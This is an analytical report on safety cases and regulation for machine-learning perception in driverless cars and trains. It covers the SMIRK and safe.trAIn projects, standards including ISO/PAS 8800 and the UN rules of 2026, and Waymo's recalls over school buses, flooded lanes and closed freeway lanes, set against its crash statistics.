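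| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first two rows are percentages of all images, including some with nobody in them, so even a perfect detector would score below 100 per cent in the first row. The network met the limit on false detections only with the monitor, but the monitor also rejected real people, raising the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to 2,927.

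Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but there are two problems with their figures. One is in the last row of the table. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but the test reports use a limit of 3 per cent. The complete component's result of 2.3 per cent is within the limit used in the test reports but does not meet the written requirement.

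The other problem is that the component too often misses the male road worker, one of only three figures in the verification images. The others are a woman in business clothes and a boy. Of the 2,762 extra misses that the monitor caused, 2,546 were of the road worker, and all were within 50 m. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so the component must have missed him in 8 to 9 per cent of the images at that range, which is above the 7 per cent limit. This does not show in the average over all three figures. The likely cause of the misses is that nobody in the training images wore similar clothes. Borg and colleagues examined the results for children separately, but not those for the road worker. The monitor also never rechecks an object it has rejected, so one wrong rejection could stop the car from braking for him at all.

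Tests of the complete system could combine pedestrian, position, speed and angle in 2,430 ways. The testers chose 25 scenarios intended to include every pair of values at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25, but two still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian was only 15 m away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit her at almost full speed. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start would have slowed the car to about 6 m/s, so the short distance alone does not explain the speed of the impact.

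Both collisions count as passed tests because the tests only required SMIRK to start braking. A component can meet its requirement even when the car hits someone, so the car's safety case also has to cover the brakes and the distance available for stopping.

### The gaps that SMIRK's developers admit

Borg and colleagues say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and that they have not systematically analysed which parts of the argument would apply to one. Their simulated roads are almost empty, and nothing appears on them unless a script adds it. A camera on a real road records animals, signs and shadows that a network may mistake for people. The objects that SMIRK had to ignore in the simulator were simple shapes such as cubes and cones. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared another, so a better radar model might have changed the results.

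The input monitor could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. Pedestrians at the edge of the image were harder to detect than others, and SMIRK found only 78 per cent of them with the monitor active.

Another gap is that the project removed most of the information on who had contributed what, because the companies involved were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the validity of their work. An assessor of a commercial safety case would normally want to know who made each judgement.

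### safe.trAIn: from a list of concerns to requirements

In their safety argument for a driverless regional train, engineers on the safe.trAIn project worked down from a hazard and also up from a list of 22 known weaknesses of machine learning, which they call AI safety concerns. They tried to show that each weakness was under control. The list includes inaccurate labels, training images that do not represent the railway, poor design choices, lack of robustness and problems after the network goes into service.

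Schnitzer and colleagues describe how to turn a concern into a verifiable requirement, meaning one that the evidence either meets or does not. Their example is a network that marks the train's track in an image. The concern "inaccurate data labels" is too vague to test, so they divide it into goals: people must label the images by a sound process, the developers must measure how much incorrect labels matter, and software must look for errors that people have missed.

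Each goal then gets its own requirements. For the first goal, annotators must pass a test on the labelling rules. Without these rules, one person might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track. For the second goal, the developers train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately altered ones. They test both on the same correctly labelled images, and the difference in quality must stay below a limit ε. Reviewers must also check more than x per cent of all labels by hand.

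Schnitzer and colleagues do not set values for ε and x. They want a team of safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts to choose them, and they acknowledge that the effect of such a limit on the safety of the whole train may be unclear. Suppose the quality score is 0.93 on synthetic images and 0.90 on real ones. The network passes if the permitted difference is 0.05 and fails if it is 0.02, but neither limit can be used to work out how many people the train would fail to detect. Some requirements contain no measurement. For example, the evidence that poor design choices have been avoided might be that n independent experts have approved the reasons for the choices made.

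Schnitzer and colleagues state that their method does not estimate the probability that a train will cause harm. It strengthens confidence that the developers have dealt with known weaknesses, but the rest of the safety case must come from other evidence. They also warn that meaning can be lost when engineers divide a broad concern into narrow goals.

### Four concerns that remained open

According to Zeller and Schnitzer, existing methods were enough for most of the concerns on the list. For four concerns, the project could not show that the risk was under control, and the reasons differ.

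| Concern | What was missing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | Convincing evidence that the gap does no harm | No adequate method found |
| Unreliability in corner cases | A way to find the rare, difficult cases within the ODD, and a dependable detector for unfamiliar scenes | No adequate method found |
| Uncertainty | Evidence that development and monitoring keep it under control | Project did not address it |
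| Data drift | A monitor that notices when conditions or performance change in service | Methods exist, but project did not apply them |

More work on the same project might have closed the last two gaps. The first two need new research, and they affect the parts of the argument that Zeller and Schnitzer consider covered. For instance, Schnitzer and colleagues test robustness in rain or poor light by altering real images, because they have too few real images of each condition. They point out that someone must then show that the altered images are realistic. If nobody can show that such synthetic images are close enough to real ones, the evidence for robustness is weaker too.

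Corner cases matter most for an obstacle detector because tests are least likely to include rare objects. Zeller and Schnitzer also require a reliable out-of-distribution detector for these cases, but the best ones tested on street scenes still missed many real hazards.

The engineers excluded a fifth concern, concept drift, as irrelevant. They assumed that obstacles will not change much, since humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. This is true of humans, but new kinds of vehicle may appear at level crossings during the 30 years a train may run.

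### What the standards leave open

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles – Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, describes how carmakers can develop an assurance argument for an AI component. The work has four phases, which are choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verification and validation. However, Zeller and Schnitzer note that it does not specify the safety requirements that the component must meet, so a carmaker that follows every phase must still decide whether a figure such as 93 per cent is enough. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through the framework for a learned object detector, but this example does not set a limit for other cars.

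UL 4600, the American standard that several railway researchers want to use for perception, applies to the whole autonomous product. It requires a safety case, an independent assessment, and indicators that show whether the claims still hold once the product is in service. It also lists many topics that developers must cover or justify omitting. Developers choose the acceptable risk and the values of the indicators.

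Rail engineers have less guidance than road engineers. Zeller and Schnitzer observe that the AI annex of EN 50716 describes the difficulties of learned functions only in abstract terms. The annex does not specify what evidence would be enough for an obstacle detector, so the safe.trAIn project had to combine the general rail safety process with AMLAS and its own list of concerns.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a cross-industry technical report on functional safety and AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first, the second needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. The report offers only guidance, which ISO and IEC have since been working to turn into requirements in a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A general document can list the properties developers should demonstrate, but it cannot set an acceptable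 miss rate for pedestrian detection, because that depends on the vehicle, its speed and how often it meets pedestrians.

A good reason not to set a single pass mark in a standard is that a detection rate adequate for a car with a second, independent sensor may be far too low for a car without one. The drawback of omitting it is that the company that wants to sell the vehicle also proposes the pass mark, and an assessor has no outside figure to compare it with.

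The EU AI Act of 2024 does not fill this gap. Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment. But the Act's detailed requirements, on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, do not apply directly to road vehicles under type-approval law or to trains under the railway interoperability directive. The European Commission must take these requirements into account when it adopts new rules on AI safety components under the sector laws. Until then, a manufacturer seeking approval for a car or train deals with the sector rules and their authorities.

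### The dispute over safety cases

One criticism of these arguments is that they are too long for anyone to judge. Zeller and Schnitzer write that SMIRK's argument is huge even for its restricted ODD, and that it is not clear whether it is complete and detailed enough. A case for a car in city traffic would have to be many times larger. Their own method has a similar weakness, because they do not claim that their lists of concerns are complete.

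A more serious criticism is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that analysts should instead look for ways a system could be unsafe. The standard example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the aircraft's safety case had failed because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

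SMIRK shows how easily this can happen without bad intent. The verification team was independent, but three of the system's own developers held the meeting at which they declared two of the main system requirements satisfied. They looked closely at children, the group they expected to be difficult, but did not comment on the road worker.

Defenders answer that an explicit argument makes such errors easier to find. Paterson and colleagues want every assumption stated, because a safety claim holds only in the context it was made for. On a checklist, SMIRK's developers could truthfully tick a box for having tested the network on independent data. Their safety case instead contains the requirement, the limit, the test data and the result for each group, so an outsider can compare them and find that two of the limits are in doubt. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*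 (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that writing down claims, evidence and points of comparison makes risks easier to review.

This defence depends on someone outside the project reading the argument. SMIRK's safety case is open, but a carmaker's is usually confidential, so the assessor may be the only outsider who can notice a changed limit. A safety case can also become a checklist if the developers produce all 34 AMLAS items without asking whether the evidence supports the claims.

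### Remedies and the evidence for them

Formal inspection has the best evidence in these projects, though it comes from a single case. Reviewers read SMIRK's requirements separately, then met to compare their findings. They identified two missing requirements, that the component must recognise people of any size and that it must recognise people of any appearance. The road worker's results cast doubt on whether SMIRK meets the second, so the inspection found a real gap, but the later tests did not follow it up properly.

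Borg and colleagues also used the separate readings to estimate how many faults remained, with a method adapted from counting wild animals. If one reviewer finds 20 faults and another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about 5 are not yet found. The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to overlook the same kind of fault, as they may when they all work on the same project.

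Bloomfield and Rushby favour recording doubts in the argument itself, as "defeaters" that its authors have to refute or openly accept. For SMIRK, one defeater might be "the monitor rejects people in unusual clothes". Addressing it would have required a separate result for each figure. Hawkins and colleagues' templates similarly mark points where developers have to justify their confidence in the data and training, in addition to reporting test results.

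Templates save work and make it harder to forget a step, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. In SMIRK, for example, a figure of 93 per cent that began as an illustration became a pass mark. Lee and colleagues propose a larger library of templates, mainly for generative AI, and try it on a government system for evaluating tenders. Such a trial can show that people can fill in the templates, but not that the resulting arguments contain fewer errors.

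Automation helps keep a safety case current. The safe.trAIn project built a software pipeline that repeats many of the tests and updates the evidence whenever the developers change the data or the network. Experts still have to interpret some of the results and decide whether they are good enough. Rerunning a test also doesn't show whether its limit was well chosen.

A better test of these remedies would be to plant known faults in several safety cases and count how many assessors find with and without each remedy. SMIRK would suit this test because its argument, images and code are public.

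## Driverless cars: approval rules and record in service

Developers of driverless cars seldom publish their full safety cases, so outsiders have to judge the cars from general descriptions of their design, regulators' files and crash statistics. The fullest public record concerns Waymo, the Alphabet company whose cars carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

### What four developers disclose

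Waymo, Mobileye, Nvidia and Tesla all use neural networks for planning as well as perception. They differ in how they check the planner's choices and how much they disclose about those checks.

In December 2025 Waymo described a large network that combines camera, radar and LiDAR data, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. A separate onboard validation layer then checks the path. This resembles the doer/checker design, but Waymo has not disclosed whether the layer has its own perception system or how often it rejects a path.

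In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo reports that features designed to stop its cars from obstructing buses and other "priority vehicles" made some cars drive past stopped school buses. According to Waymo, the functions that detect people and avoid collisions worked normally throughout, so a car can do something illegal and dangerous even when its collision avoidance works as designed.

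Mobileye has published the most about the logic of its checks. It limits driving commands with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and it builds one model of the surroundings from cameras and another from radar and LiDAR. For questions such as where the lane runs, it uses a primary system, a fallback and a "guardian" that checks whether the primary system's answer is valid. If the guardian rejects that answer, the car uses the fallback's. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail at once. If each fails independently once in 1,000 occasions, that happens about three times in a million. The actual rate depends on how often they fail together, as with redundant detectors on trains.

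Nvidia supplies driving software to carmakers. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end network drives while a conventional "safety stack" runs in parallel as a guardrail. A human driver supervises both, so the system has not had to show that it is safe without one. Nvidia has said less about how the car resolves disagreements between the network and the safety stack.

Tesla has described a network that turns camera images into driving commands, but it has not described an independent checker in comparable detail. Because its cars rely on cameras, an onboard checker would probably use the same images as the network, and glare could mislead both.

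None of the four has published enough data for an outsider to calculate how often its planner and its check fail together. An approval authority can demand this evidence in confidence, but only if the law gives it that power.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The two sets have similar technical content but belong to different treaties.

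The UN Regulation is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell the vehicle. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle rules. The Global Technical Regulation is a model for national law that countries without type approval can also use. During the negotiations, the United States said it would publish the draft for public comment. China said its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

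GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the Global Technical Regulation requires of a manufacturer:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks;
- a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task safely;
- virtual, track and road tests;
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the manufacturer's safety management must be audited and its simulators must meet credibility criteria. The vehicle must record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

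The UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties do so. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force earlier, about a month after adoption.

A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Sidley, a law firm, similarly notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules set no single performance threshold.

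Fixed tests are less suited to driving software than to brakes. A car that stops within a set distance from 100 km/h on a dry track will stop in much the same distance on similar roads. But a track test covers few of the situations that driving software must handle, and developers could train a network on the published test scenarios until it passes them, without improving how it drives in other situations. A robotaxi in Phoenix and a lorry on a German motorway would also need different tests.

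Without a common pass mark, two authorities may judge the same evidence differently. Draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is meant to narrow these differences. It adds no obligations but explains how to structure a safety case, how to show that a simulator is credible, and which events in service are serious enough to report.

In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the draft count animals as road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Others replied that the draft already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The drafters postponed the decision.

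GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a paper titled "Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence" among the documents behind the Global Technical Regulation. The main duties, however, apply to the complete driving system. A manufacturer has to show that the vehicle drives safely whether a neural network or a hand-written rule chooses the manoeuvre. This approach avoids arguments about what counts as AI, but it leaves open what evidence an authority should demand about training data or retraining.

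*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules as a beginning, not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they need no federal approval to put them on the road. The standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but do not specify how driving software must behave near a school bus. In its recall reports on driving errors, Waymo reports a safety defect and leaves the fields for a breached standard empty.

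NHTSA mostly acts once vehicles are in use. It can open an investigation, demand information and press a manufacturer to recall its vehicles. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns one such petition, which alleges that Tesla's Robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. On 9 October 2026, the agency opened a review covering about 1,000 vehicles to decide whether to grant the petition. The document lists no crashes.

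Waymo owns its fleet and can update it remotely, so a recall need not bring any car back to a workshop, and the company may file one after the cars have received the remedy. It may also file before a remedy exists, as it did in May 2026 after finding that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps. NHTSA told the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

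States can impose their own restrictions. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, but the company's cars continued to drive on other roads.

Type approval lets an authority look for faults before they can endanger passengers and pedestrians. But it might not have prevented Waymo's best-known error, which appeared in an update to cars already in service. Under the UN rules, catching such an error would depend on the manufacturer's safety management and on monitoring after deployment.

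### The school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September.

According to Waymo's recall report, the cars already had features to avoid obstructing priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus's stop arm was still out. The planning priority became dangerous only when the predictions changed, so testing prediction and planning separately could easily have missed the problem.

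Waymo dates the first known school-bus case to 22 September 2025, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel approached a stopped school bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove across the front of the bus and along its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By then Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

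Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour in October while analysing why cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October a company committee decided to deploy a fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo released the fix in stages from 5 November and says all affected vehicles had it by 17 November. After the update, the cars no longer prioritised avoiding an obstruction over staying stopped for the bus.

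On 24 November 2025, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, told Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), that the agency knew of 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas. Topka asked whether the company had developed a fix, would file a recall, and would stop driving when children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested. In one incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

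The district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. Some of the security videos show human drivers also passing school buses, beside the automated cars (Education Week, 2026).

On 10 December Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate manufacturers, began its own inquiry in January 2026. A separate federal investigation, opened on 28 January, concerns a Waymo car that struck and injured a child near a school. NHTSA's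 *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) does not connect that crash with the school-bus software.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 vehicles. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. Opening a recall query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". The lack of citations does not show that no car has passed a school bus since March, because even the first known case led to no citation.

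The agency's statement is also weaker than it sounds. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query opened more than 50 weeks after that. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 85 per cent would have come after the fix. A bare majority in that period would therefore be compatible with a large fall in the rate, especially as the fleet grew. Judging the fix requires knowing how many incidents occurred and how many buses the cars met in each period. According to Bot Mutiny, whose writers read the filing, the agency marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

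The later incidents do not necessarily have the same cause. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a case in Austin in which a car stopped behind a school bus, received assistance from a human operator in Michigan and then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. A fault in the remote instructions, or in how the car used them, would need a different remedy from the one Waymo deployed in 2025.

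### Closed freeway lanes and an obstructed officer

A fix also failed to stop Waymo's cars from entering closed parts of freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

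It said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or may not have recognised the construction zone. The June update addressed both possible causes and also made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and all 3,871 vehicles had the update by 29 June.

Eight more incidents in closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo then issued an update intended to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but three cars entered lanes closed with cones a few days later. In another incident, a car tried to pass a police vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. California called the freeway service "an imminent hazard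 to public safety" and stopped it. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerns cars entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents. It was still working on a remedy, so for now it has removed freeways from the cars' operational design domain (ODD), which keeps them out of closed freeway lanes.

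The other recall concerns intersections where police or emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision involving a Waymo car that had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

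### Whether a command check would have helped

Waymo's filings do not show that a learned component caused any of these errors. A hand-written priority rule can produce the same command as a badly trained network. A check on the final command can catch an error whatever its source, but only if the command breaks one of the check's rules.

| Error | Would a check for collisions reject the command? | Rule that would |
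|---|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus | No, if the path is clear | Stay stopped while the lights flash or the stop arm is out |
| Driving into a flooded lane | Only if it treats deep water as an obstacle | Stop before water that may be too deep |
| Entering a closed freeway lane | No, if the lane is empty | Treat a row of cones as a wall |
| Moving off when an officer is hidden | Possibly, if the other vehicle is visible | Keep to the last signal until someone changes it |

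A rule check would probably have caught the original school-bus error. The cars had already recognised the bus and were yielding to it, so the check could have used the same detection. To prevent a case like the one involving the operator in Michigan, the check would also have to apply to instructions from remote staff. But if nobody could override the rule, a car might wait indefinitely behind a bus that had broken down with its arm out.

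Flooding is similar, because the car had already detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Deciding when water should make the car stop is harder, because stopping for every puddle on a fast road would cause rear-end collisions, and a camera may not show how deep the water is.

Whether a separate rule would have kept the car out of a closed lane depends on which of Waymo's two causes applied. The rule would have stopped the car if the software recognised the construction zone but gave it too little weight. If the software did not recognise the zone, the checker would need its own way to do so. A geometric monitor such as Perception Simplex would detect each cone as an obstacle, but it would also register the gap between two cones as wide enough for a car. Someone has to program or train the system to treat separate cones as one barrier. A list of planned closures from the road authority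 helps with roadworks, but not with lanes that police close after a crash.

In the intersection case, the car must retain the officer's signal. If an officer signals "stop" and a lorry then hides the officer for three seconds, the car must not treat the intersection as uncontrolled. The public description of the collision is too brief to show whether a check on crossing traffic would have prevented it.

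The speeding alleged in the Tesla petition would be the easiest to prevent. Software can cap the car's speed, as long as it has correct data on where the school zone is and when the lower limit applies.

These rules all come from known errors, so they may not cover the next incident. A collision envelope is more general because it covers any object the car might hit, but it would have allowed several of these manoeuvres. Road safety also depends on conventions that keep cars away from places where a child or a construction worker may suddenly appear.

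### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a claim Rivers reports alongside the recalls. The strength of the evidence depends on how many crashes the percentage is based on. If the fleet had one serious crash over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20, the reduction would be 95 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 72 to nearly 100 per cent. With five crashes against 100, the reduction would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 88 and 98 per cent.

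In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, all from Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver against a human benchmark. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than their benchmark, and 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

Di Lillo and colleagues, from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. They counted two claims for bodily injury, 92 per cent fewer than the roughly 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. If the 26 is treated as exact, the confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 72 to 99 per cent. Insurance claims avoid some of the problems of police reports, which miss many minor crashes, but they cover only harm for which someone makes a claim.

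Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote both studies, and the company has an interest in the result. That does not make the figures wrong, and the stronger objections are to the comparison with human drivers. Human crash rates vary with the road, the time of day and the age of the car, so researchers have to adjust for these and for unreported crashes. Results from city streets also do not apply to freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

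The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the UN rules require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, a stricter standard than the average driver. If excluding impaired drivers lowered the human rate of serious crashes by 30 per cent, an 85 per cent reduction would shrink to 79 per cent. This objection weakens the claim but does not overturn it for injuries.

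The evidence on deaths is more limited. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but Kalra and Paddock's comparison with human drivers requires 275 million miles without a death. At two million miles a week, the fleet would reach that distance in spring 2027, or earlier if it keeps growing.

Koopman objected that each software update may invalidate earlier experience, and the August 2025 release is a clear example. All the miles in both studies were driven before that release. They were good evidence about the fleet at the time, but they could not have shown an error that the release introduced later.

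### Fewer crashes, and the same error again

A driverless fleet can repeat a dangerous error without a noticeable change in its injury rate. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, or 104 million a year. At the American rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about one death and 80 reported injuries over that distance. Suppose the driverless fleet has 16 injuries, 80 per cent fewer. If its cars also wrongly pass 50 stopped school buses a year and one pass in 100 injures a child, that error adds half an injury a year on average, raising the total to 16.5. Chance alone commonly moves the total by about four in either direction, so even if the error became twice as common, nobody would notice it in the injury rate.

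Crash statistics omit many dangerous errors. None of the 11 freeway incidents of autumn 2026 led to a crash, although cars drove in lanes where people might have been working. Eleven incidents are far too few to show that such incidents are safe, because even with no collisions among them, the data are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision in almost one in four.

Driverless cars' errors are also more alike than those of human drivers, because cars with the same software may all respond to the same line of cones in the same way, as the seven cars did in the Bay Area on 18 May. An error that would be an isolated lapse in a person can recur wherever the fleet meets the same situation, until the developer changes the software or keeps the cars away.

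Shared software also makes the error easier to correct. A successful update improves every car within days, far faster than a regulator could retrain millions of human drivers. In the example above, withdrawing the whole fleet would prevent half an injury a year from the school-bus error but cause 64 that the driverless cars would have avoided, if human drivers drove the same miles instead. This favours narrow restrictions, such as California's freeway ban or the Austin school district's request that the cars stop driving at school times.

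A developer can correct the error and keep the benefit, so the low average is not a reason to tolerate it. To check that the error has been corrected, a regulator needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met, how many they passed, and which software version each car was running. American regulators learned of the Atlanta incident from the media because no crash had occurred. The UN rules require continuous monitoring and reporting, and the draft guidance sets thresholds for critical occurrences. Whether this reporting reveals the next repeated error early will depend on whether those thresholds include dangerous driving in which nobody is hit.
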